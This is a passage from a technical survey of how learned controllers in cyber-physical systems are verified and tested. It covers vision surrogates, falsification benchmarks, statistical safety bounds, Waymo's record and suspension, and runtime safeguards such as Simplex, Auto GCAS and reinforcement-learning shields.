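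Their surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN). It consists of two networks trained against each other, one to generate images and one to tell them apart from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading error, plus two numbers, called latents, that account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that takes these four numbers instead of an image, and existing tools can compute bounds on its output.

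Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They found that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, is close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They could not show that the aircraft stays on the runway from some states where it is near the edge and pointing outwards.

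To make this possible, they had to reduce colour pictures from a flight simulator to 8 by 16 grey pixels and train a simpler network to copy the original generator. One attempt at this simpler network produced only images of the gaps between dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash. To detect such failures, they measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce.

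The earlier method lost the link between state and action and rounded the result outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues made the analysis more precise by keeping this link and calculating two steps at once, which reduced the final region around the runway centre from 661 cells to 240.

They then tried a harder problem, in which a car has to brake for a stationary vehicle. A car at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres in a control period of 0.05 seconds, but each cell is 60 centimetres long. Rounding outwards lets the computed position jump by a whole cell per step, so a car 60 metres away appears to reach the obstacle within five seconds. Because of this error, the method could not prove any cell safe when it calculated one step at a time. When it calculated three steps at once, it proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found crashes from another 3,463,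 and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

The proof was easier when the controller made 10 decisions per second instead of 20. Only 7.4 percent of the cells remained unresolved, although the car crashed from slightly more cells. Because fast control is harder to verify, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tested their continuous-time method on the taxiing aircraft.

### Surrogates without random inputs

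The latents of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of values corresponds to real conditions. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that verifiers therefore have to choose wide ranges, which produce some images the camera would never take. Their surrogate has no latents and generates exactly one image per state. They call it a world model, a general term for networks that learn to predict what an environment looks like.

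They also trained it to be most accurate where accuracy affects the controller. They covered small patches of each training image, measured how much the controller's action changed, and gave the influential pixels more weight in the training loss. A second term in the loss penalised any difference between the controller's actions for the real and generated images.

On four benchmarks, the bounds on how well the system meets its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with this surrogate than with a GAN. But a model with one image per state can't represent a change in lighting. The surrogate is also specific to one controller, because another controller may respond to different pixels.

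*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces the latents but gives them a physical meaning. In its colour model of the braking scene, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof covers a range of conditions that people can understand and check. The analysis lets the sun's height change freely between images, which is unrealistic but only makes the proof more conservative.

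### The emergency-braking study

Akinwande and colleagues used the same braking task as Cai and colleagues, in which a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. The state consists of the distance to the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, a vision network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A second network computes how hard to brake from this estimate and the true speed.

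They divided the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. In each cell, they first ran 5,000 random simulations to look for a collision (falsification). If they found none, they tried the following methods in order until one proved the cell safe: forward analysis, refinement (tighter bounds and smaller cells), symbolic analysis (several steps as one calculation), and backward analysis combined with the forward results, as in FABRIC.

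The table shows how many cells each analysis settled. The grayscale version uses the GAN from Cai and colleagues, and the colour version uses the new world model:

| | Grayscale | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe: forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe: refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Safe: symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Safe: backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Open | 0 | 1,825 |

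On grayscale images, the procedure verified 6,536 cells and left none undecided. It took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), about 1,030 of them on the cells that the earlier method had left undecided. Backward analysis settled more cells than all the other proof methods combined. Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why symbolic analysis contributed so little.

The colour version is unfinished but not stuck. It has taken 550 GPU-hours so far, and 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that it will take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, assuming the remaining cells need as much GPU time as in the grayscale version.

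A cell can be falsified even if the controller makes no mistake. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² without a braking command, and full braking adds 5.40 m/s², so it can slow at no more than 7.93 m/s². From 30 m/s, it needs at least 30²/(2 × 7.93), or about 57 metres, to stop. If it starts 50 metres from the obstacle at that speed, it hits it at about 10 m/s at least, whatever the controller does.

By a rough count, 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a start from which even immediate full braking fails. That is about 95 percent of the falsified cells, so a better controller could make only about 150 more cells safe. A falsified cell may contain safe starts, since one failing start is enough to falsify the whole cell.

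### Faithful or easy to verify

A small surrogate can be faithful. The new colour model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour GAN, but its images are closer to the simulator's. It scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and the GAN scored 0.49. The comparison may favour the new model, because the test images come from the same set of simulated drives as its training images. Size matters in practice because the verification problem did not fit into the memory of an H100, a graphics processor built for AI, when the GAN was the surrogate.

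The conflict is clearer in the choice of conditions, since every condition added to the surrogate gives the verifier more images to cover. The grayscale GAN takes four random numbers from a standard normal distribution, but both verification studies cover only values within 0.01 of zero. All four numbers fall in that range about four times in a billion draws, so the grayscale proof covers almost none of the variation the GAN can produce and is close to a proof for one image per distance. The colour proof covers every height of the sun, but not rain or fog.

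The vision network involves a similar conflict. The original colour version of the task uses attention layers, which let the network weigh each part of an image against the others. Verifiers can only bound these layers loosely or slowly, so Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network for their main colour result. They also compared three vision networks on the same task, with 10 GPU-hours each:

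| Vision network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The proof took almost an hour per verified cell for the most accurate network and about five minutes for the convolutional one. The easiest network to verify is therefore one that engineers might not choose for the car.

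All the braking results apply to the surrogate, not the camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the two. They measured the similarity on simulated images from a single virtual town and have not yet trained a surrogate on real camera data. They also don't claim to cover rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

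## What can simulation and road testing find, and what can they show?

Simulations found every unsafe cell in the grayscale version of the emergency-braking study, and the researchers needed proofs only for the other cells. Simulation requires only a program that can run the loop, not equations or bounds on a network's output, so engineers can also use it on systems far too large for the proof tools.

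### Turning a requirement into a number

A search works better if the computer can measure how close each run came to failing. Signal temporal logic (STL) makes this possible. An STL formula starts from comparisons such as "speed is below 120" and combines them with "not", "and", "or" and words about time, mainly "always" and "eventually", each with an interval. Every formula has a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it:

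| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed < 120, at one moment | 120 − speed |
| not A | minus the value of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A, during an interval | the smallest value of A in the interval |
| eventually A, during an interval | the largest value of A in the interval |

A requirement might be that a car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Its robustness value is the smallest margin during that time, which is 120 minus the highest speed. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through this example with a simulated car with an automatic transmission. With full throttle at first and none later, the car peaked at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, giving a value of 0.42. It went over 120 shortly afterwards, but the requirement doesn't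 cover that period. With full throttle throughout, the car reached 120.2 within the 20 seconds, and the value was −0.21.

Falsification then becomes a minimization problem. The search algorithm proposes throttle and brake signals, runs the simulation, computes the robustness value and uses it to choose the next signals. It stops when the value drops below zero, because that run is a counterexample.

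### The scale problem

The robustness value can mislead a search when a requirement combines signals in different units. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness value is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first four seconds.

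| Peak engine speed (rpm) | Peak speed, first 4 s | The two numbers | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | 30 | 400 and 5 | 400 |
| 3,400 | 36 | 400 and −1 | 400 |
| 2,990 | 36 | −10 and −1 | −1 |

The second run is much closer to a violation than the first, since only the engine speed still has to come down. But both have a value of 400, so a search algorithm guided by that value will not favor the second. Engine speeds run into the thousands and hide any change in the car's speed. The tool ForeSee avoids this by measuring the margin for only part of the formula and treating the rest as true or false. It tries different parts to find which ones lead to a violation.

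### The 2026 falsification results

The competition that compares proof tools also has a category for falsification. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe this year's results. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organizers then checked the submitted counterexamples with a separate program where they could. The eight tools choose their inputs in very different ways:

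- ARIsTEO and FlexiFal learn a fast approximate model of the system and search that.
- CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent to cause a violation.
- FalCAuN learns a finite-state model and applies a model checker to it.
- ForeSee combines a tree search over the parts of the formula with numerical optimization.
- Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimization, which predicts the most promising inputs from earlier results.
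- ATheNA adds hints that an engineer writes by hand for each requirement.
- GLLMPro asks a language model, GPT-5, to propose the inputs.

Khandait and colleagues also report results for random sampling, which ignores the robustness value. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten for some of the requirements, with the average number of simulations in brackets. In this round, the inputs had a fixed format, and most of them stay constant for a set time and then jump. A dash means that there is no reported result:

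| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Car: stays in third gear for 2.5 s after shifting | 10 (1.5) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) |
| Car: if engine below 3,000 rpm, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| Engine: fuel mixture settles after a throttle jump | 0 | – | 10 (2.5) | 10 (1.3) |
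| Row of cars: a condition on two gaps | 10 (37) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |
| Pacemaker: 8 to 15 paces in 10 s | 6 (576) | – | 0 | 10 (4.8) |

The averages cover only successful attempts, so they flatter a tool that often fails.

Random sampling is a surprisingly strong competitor. Excluding some artificial benchmarks, it found a violation in all ten attempts for 15 of the 24 requirements in this round. For the rule that the car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, random sampling needed 21 simulations on average, fewer than ForeSee, GLLMPro or CRLFal. A large share of all inputs violate such requirements, so finding a violation is weak evidence of a tool's quality. Results also depend on the input format. When teams could choose the shape of the inputs, random sampling broke the first-gear rule in only one of ten attempts.

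It found no violations of five requirements, including the speed limit. Breaking the speed limit requires high throttle and low brake for 20 seconds. The throttle setting changes every five seconds, and the chance that four random settings in a row are all above 95 percent is about 1 in 160,000. ATheNA also failed in all ten attempts, even though its hint for this requirement was to keep the throttle high and the brake low.

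Results on the requirements that combine engine speed and car speed suggest that the scale problem is real. ARIsTEO, which uses the ordinary robustness value, succeeded in ten, four and six attempts on three of them, while random sampling succeeded in all 30. ForeSee also succeeded every time and needed roughly half to two-thirds as many simulations as random sampling. CRLFal needed far fewer simulations than ForeSee.

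In 2025, a tool called FReaK found a violation in the steam-condenser benchmark in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no other tool found a violation that year. Anyone who looked only at the 2026 results might have concluded that the condenser meets its requirement.

### Language models as search algorithms

In every attempt, GLLMPro made the car exceed the speed limit in its first simulation. An ordinary optimizer could do this only by luck, because it has no information about the system before its first result. GLLMPro's prompt includes the requirement and the names of the signals, so GPT-5 can infer without a simulation that more throttle makes the car go faster.

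Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a similar tool to measure how much the names help. With numbered inputs and only robustness values as feedback, a small language model needed 25 simulations on average to find inputs that broke the speed limit, and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt also included the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", the same model always succeeded, after 1.4 simulations on average. The benchmark dates from 2015, so the model's training data may also have included it.

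Including the recorded speeds and the moment when the run came closest to a violation helped with a harder requirement. With a larger model, the tool would have ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements taken from the 2025 competition.

The advantage disappears when the names don't suggest an answer. GLLMPro did worse than random sampling on the row of cars, where the requirement nests several conditions on the gaps between them. The other tool never broke two of the gear requirements. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness value stays the same over wide ranges of inputs and gives the model no guidance. With a limit of 100 simulations per attempt, that tool also broke the main requirement for a magnet under neural network control in only one of ten attempts, while random sampling always broke it, after 39 simulations on average.

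Language models are also slow. The larger model took about 80 seconds per proposal on the car benchmark, so the method is useful mainly when each simulation takes a long time. Both tools used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### From a counterexample to its cause

A counterexample proves that the system can fail, but it often contains many details irrelevant to the failure. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, study a simulated car that crashes on a track with up to 15 obstacles. They define an explanation as a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the same crash when all the others are removed. "The same crash" means that the car hits the same obstacle, since removing one may make it hit another. Only obstacles that the car's sensor had detected can be part of an explanation, because an undetected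 obstacle can't have affected the steering.

Trying every combination of ten obstacles takes 1,024 simulations. Their faster method works like this:

1. Remove random combinations of obstacles and record which removals prevent the crash.
2. Give each obstacle a responsibility score. It is 1 if removing that obstacle alone prevents the crash, 1/2 if one other obstacle has to go too, and so on.
3. Start with an empty track and add obstacles in order of their scores until the original crash happens again.
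4. Check whether a smaller set of these obstacles is enough.

In 32 crashes, the typical explanation contained two or three obstacles. With 15 obstacles on the track, the median number of simulations fell from 1,152 to 399 when the first step used 200 of them. When the first step used only 100, the scores were so poor that the method took longer than trying every combination.

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and many obstacles can end up with the same score. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore move obstacles instead. They score each obstacle as 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest total shift they found that prevents the crash. In one example, removing any of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so all five scored 1 under removal, although only three were part of the explanation.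 With the new score, those three got 0.55, 0.66 and 0.90, and the other two got 0.36 and 0.38. The new ranking also reduced the number of simulations in tests with two driving simulators.

Both methods find causes in the surroundings, not in the software. For the Tempe crash, they would have identified the woman with the bicycle as a cause, but engineers would still have had to discover that the software discarded her previous positions whenever it reclassified her.

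### What a series of successes proves

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The neural network in the study by Prebet and colleagues drove 1,000 random simulations without a crash, but by this bound it could still crash in up to 0.3 percent of such runs.

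The bound applies only to runs from the same source. In the competition, random sampling failed to break the speed limit in ten attempts. If each attempt used all 1,500 simulations, there were 15,000 runs without a violation, so at most about 0.02 percent of random inputs break the requirement. But the failure is still easy to cause, because a driver who keeps the pedal on the floor breaks the requirement every time.

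In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used this calculation to ask how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car has at most this rate, it would have to drive, without a single death,

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

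A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Other questions take even more driving to answer. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than people, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. Testing the rate of less serious events takes far less driving. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

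These figures assume that the risk per mile stays the same throughout testing. A developer that updates its software every few weeks is strictly testing several versions of the car, and the risk may differ between them.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Simulation can make rare failures more common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the real probability density of a disturbance x, and q(x) the density that the tester uses instead. The tester draws N disturbances from q and estimates the failure probability as

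(1/N) · Σ p(x)/q(x), with the sum taken over the runs that fail.

Failures that q makes ten times more frequent than in reality therefore count only a tenth each. Suppose an aircraft fails when a gust from the left is more than four standard deviations above average. If gusts are normally distributed, this happens about once in 32,000 runs. If the tester centers the gust distribution on the failure threshold, half the runs fail, and 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the failure probability with a typical error of about 7 percent. Ordinary simulation would need about 7 million runs for the same accuracy.

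The method assumes that p is correct and that q covers every kind of failure. If equally strong gusts from the right also bring the aircraft down, the shifted simulation will practically never produce one. The estimate will then be half the true value, though its apparent error will still be 7 percent. When runs include many disturbances, the weight of each run is a product of many ratios, so a handful of runs can dominate the estimate.

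Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure rather than estimating the overall probability of failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances step by step, receiving a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. If five gusts of 1.5 standard deviations would crash the aircraft as surely as one gust of five standard deviations, the algorithm should find the five smaller gusts, because that sequence is roughly 1,000 times as likely. A more probable counterexample is harder for engineers to dismiss as far-fetched. But "most likely" depends on the assumed probabilities, and the search may miss a likelier failure.

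Some methods extrapolate from few runs by fitting a statistical model to the robustness values. Part-X, which belongs to Ψ-TaLiRo, uses such a model to estimate what share of all inputs breaks a requirement. For the rule about staying in second gear, it gave a 95 percent upper bound of zero, which can't be right because Part-X itself found violations in all ten attempts. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that over 1 percent of inputs break the rule. Khandait and colleagues do not analyze these bounds in depth, but the example shows why it is risky to rely on a bound without checking the model behind it.

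### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no such model, and engineers don't have to know anything about the controller, the plant or the distribution of the robustness values. Suppose they run the loop 99 times and sort the values. If the next run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the fifth-lowest of the 99 values is therefore at most 5 percent. If the fifth-lowest value is 3, the engineers can say with 95 percent probability that the next run will meet its requirement with a margin of at least 3.

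They do have to assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the runs makes no difference. A software update violates this assumption, as does testing in summer and then driving in winter. Feedback can violate it too. Suppose a car predicts where pedestrians will walk, and engineers measure its prediction errors on drives where it kept its distance. If the errors are small, the engineers may let the car pass closer. Pedestrians may then react differently, so that the measured errors no longer apply.

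The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 5 percent of drives take place in fog, all of them could fall below the bound and the 95 percent guarantee would still hold. Accounting for rare failures still takes many runs, about a million for a bound that holds for all but one run in a million.

### Waymo's safety record and its freeway suspension

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation requires. According to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026).

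A difference of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have had about 200 reported injuries over that distance, and 82 percent fewer would be about 36. The main uncertainty is whether the human drivers are comparable, since the result depends on the choice of roads and on how many human crashes go unreported. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Even if no one had died, 270 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show that the cars are no worse than the human average of 2013.

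On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. These entries had continued after similar incidents in May, despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

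The safety record and the suspension are compatible. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody is not counted as an injury crash, but it breaks a requirement that matters a great deal to the people working there. Even if such mistakes did cause injuries, they could be too rare to change the average much. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 passes a freeway closure, which would be 2,700 of the 270 million miles. If the cars injured someone on one in every 500 of those miles, that would add only five or six injuries to the total, but the risk to road workers would be very high. The suspension also does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who drive into construction zones too. That comparison would require knowing how often each does so per closure passed.

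The average is also weak evidence about the software that Waymo will use next. It combines miles from different versions, and a correction for construction zones could work, fail or cause a new problem elsewhere. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new version enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to test it on about 3,000 closures without it entering one. Waymo would probably have to simulate most of them, and the simulated closures would have to resemble real ones. The closures would also have to differ from one another. Sending 3,000 cars past the same closure would be closer to one trial than to 3,000, because all the cars in a fleet can make the same mistake in the same place.

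## What can be done when a controller cannot be proved safe?

Engineers often end up with a controller that performs well in tests but that no tool can prove safe. They can add a runtime monitor, which overrides the controller when necessary, or change the controller until a proof succeeds. In both cases, the intervention may have to come well before anything looks wrong.

### Why blocking the last bad action is too late

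Blocking only the actions that lead directly to an unsafe state is not enough, because the action that made the failure unavoidable may have come many steps earlier (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, 2026).

Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step, the controller can raise the speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it, and the car then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, only braking avoids an immediate crash, so a filter that looks one step ahead makes the car brake. The car slows to 2 and moves through both free cells. At the next step, even braking moves it one cell forward, into the wall.

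From speed v, the car needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells to stop, so at speed 3 it needed three. It made its mistake one step before the filter intervened, for example by accelerating from speed 2 with five free cells ahead. If it had kept its speed, it would have had three free cells left and needed only one to stop.

A state is lost if it is not yet unsafe but no available action can prevent a later failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, but it would need more than 100 metres to stop. A useful safeguard has to keep the system out of lost states as well as unsafe ones.

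### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the best-known safeguard of this kind in the 1990s. His Simplex architecture combines an unverified main controller, a simple verified backup controller, and a switch that selects which of them acts. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

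The switch applies the following rule in every control period:

1. Compute the state that the main controller's action would lead to.
2. Check whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there.
3. If so, carry out the action. Otherwise, let the backup act now.

If the backup can keep the system safe from the first state, it can do so from every later one, because each later state either passed the check or was reached with the backup in control. The car's braking rule works the same way, since it lets the car accelerate only when it could still stop afterwards.

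Hobbs and colleagues simulate a simple case. A vehicle starts at rest 1.75 metres from a wall, can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and makes ten decisions per second. The main controller always wants to accelerate. The table shows the moment of the switch:

| Seconds | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.905 | 0.845 |
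| 1.4, if it accelerates again | 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The backup therefore has to start braking after 1.3 seconds, when the vehicle is still 90 centimetres from the wall.

The proof makes no assumption about the main controller, so the controller can be a neural network or a person, and developers can update it without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as the runtime layer for systems with learned components, because complete verification of realistic ones is not yet feasible.

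The backup and the switch still have to work, however. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the main controller. In the Uber test car in Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking could have served as a backup, but it was inactive.

### Cautious backups and missing backups

A common objection to backup controllers is that they make a system too cautious. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its backup controller decelerates the car at 8 metres per second squared, but 50 metres at 4. With the weaker backup, the switch has to intervene twice as far from an obstacle, even if the main controller was about to brake hard.

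The switch can check whether the current state lies in a region, computed in advance, from which the backup always succeeds. This check is fast, but for complex systems the computed region may be much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the computer can simulate the backup's maneuver from the current state and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe. This usually accepts more states, but the prediction gets less reliable as the maneuver gets longer. If disturbances matter, the computer has to predict a set of trajectories. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes a car that computes such a set while driving and switches to its backup if the set touches an obstacle or the reachable set of another vehicle.

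Current designs still face this trade-off. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) observes that rules that check only one control period ahead take little computing but are conservative when the precomputed region is small. Some newer designs therefore extend the region during operation by running a reachability analysis whenever the next step would leave it.

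A more serious objection is that there may be no safe fallback. An airplane cannot stop where it is, as a car can. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that airplanes circle in clear airspace and that spacecraft move to a safe orbit. Even then, the controller that gets the vehicle there may be too complex to verify.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. In each period, the backup proposes a complete sequence of actions, and the switch checks whether the main controller's next action followed by this sequence is safe. If so, the system carries out the action and stores the sequence; otherwise, it follows the last stored sequence. A bad proposal therefore reduces performance but not safety. With this method, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks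 provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

No switching rule can prevent failure if the system starts in a state with no safe sequence of control actions, or if a disturbance larger than the model allows pushes it into such a state. The controller can then only reduce the damage, for example by braking before an unavoidable crash.

### Switching back and forth

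Switching also adds its own feedback, because each intervention changes the state that the next decision depends on. In the example with the wall, the main controller accelerates forward again as soon as the switch allows it. By direct calculation, the vehicle ends up moving back and forth within a centimetre of the wall, alternating between 0.2 seconds of full acceleration and 0.2 seconds of full braking.

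This effect is called chattering. It can wear out motors and brakes and is unpleasant for passengers, but it doesn't undermine the safety proof, which holds for any sequence of switches. However, the proof doesn't show that the system settles down. Switching between two good controllers can make a loop unstable, as some patterns of missed deadlines did with the water tank.

The usual remedy is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a minimum time or a safe distance. This reduces chattering but delays the return to the main controller.

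### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot as the main controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery started now and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It is latched, so once triggered it keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

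The prediction is necessary because recovery takes a lot of altitude. By a rough calculation, an aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 400 knots loses about 1,000 feet during the pull-up, and nearly 500 more for every second the pull-up is delayed.

In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting at him to recover when Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

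The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid the ground.

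The published counts of saves differ slightly. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by one of the developers, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The system also activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. According to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), the Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one definite.

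These disagreements are hard to avoid because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. The 2016 case is clear because the pilot was unconscious, but in other cases a conscious pilot might have pulled up in time. DefenceTalk reports that Air Force F-16s had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which the aircraft flew into the ground, killing 24 people. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such accidents, but a list of saves can't confirm this because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

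### When the monitor loses its sensors

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the main controller can fail with it. This happened to an F-16 in South Korea on 6 May 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. About 11 seconds after takeoff, while in cloud, the aircraft lost part of its electrical power, which corrupted the navigation data. The pilot's main horizon display then showed false angles without any warning. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) needed the same data, so it reported a failure and stopped working. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover, and ejected about 700 feet above the ground. He survived with minor injuries, but the aircraft was destroyed.

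Auto GCAS is designed to switch itself off if a system it depends on has failed. If it acted on a false horizon, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The first version of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX kept acting on a false reading, with fatal results. However, switching off Auto GCAS also removes its protection when the pilot may need it most.

Giving the monitor its own sensors would help with some faults, but those sensors can still share a power supply with the controller's sensors or be misled by the same conditions. Engineers can also add monitors that check whether the data is recent and plausible, though these won't detect every false value. Bulusu argues that no single defense is enough, because a monitor that checks the software, for example, doesn't stop an attacker from feeding false signals to the sensors.

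### Shields for reinforcement learning

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can be dangerous even during training, because it learns partly by trying random actions. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed adding a shield, which allows only actions that keep the system out of states from which failure can no longer be prevented. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or check each action the learner chooses and replace it if it is unsafe.

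To build a shield, a program divides the possible situations into a finite number of states and works backwards from failure. For the car on the row of cells, it first marks speed 2 with no free cells as lost, because every action leads into the wall. It then marks speed 3 with two free cells, because every action leads either into the wall or to a state it has already marked. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield then blocks any action that leads to a marked state, so it would have stopped the car from accelerating with five free cells ahead.

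The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables, so later researchers tried to avoid computing the whole shield in advance. Kresse and colleagues describe shields that do some of the computation during operation. They also cite a 2024 method by Davide Corsi and colleagues that verifies the controller offline, then activates the shield only in regions where verification revealed possible problems.

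A controller trained with a shield may not learn to avoid dangerous actions, because it may never experience their consequences. Unless the training also penalizes blocked actions, the controller may be unsafe without its shield.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a filter adjust the main controller's action instead of replacing it completely. Like a barrier certificate, it is a function h that is positive inside a safe set and zero at the edge. The filter allows only actions for which

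h′ ≥ −a·h,

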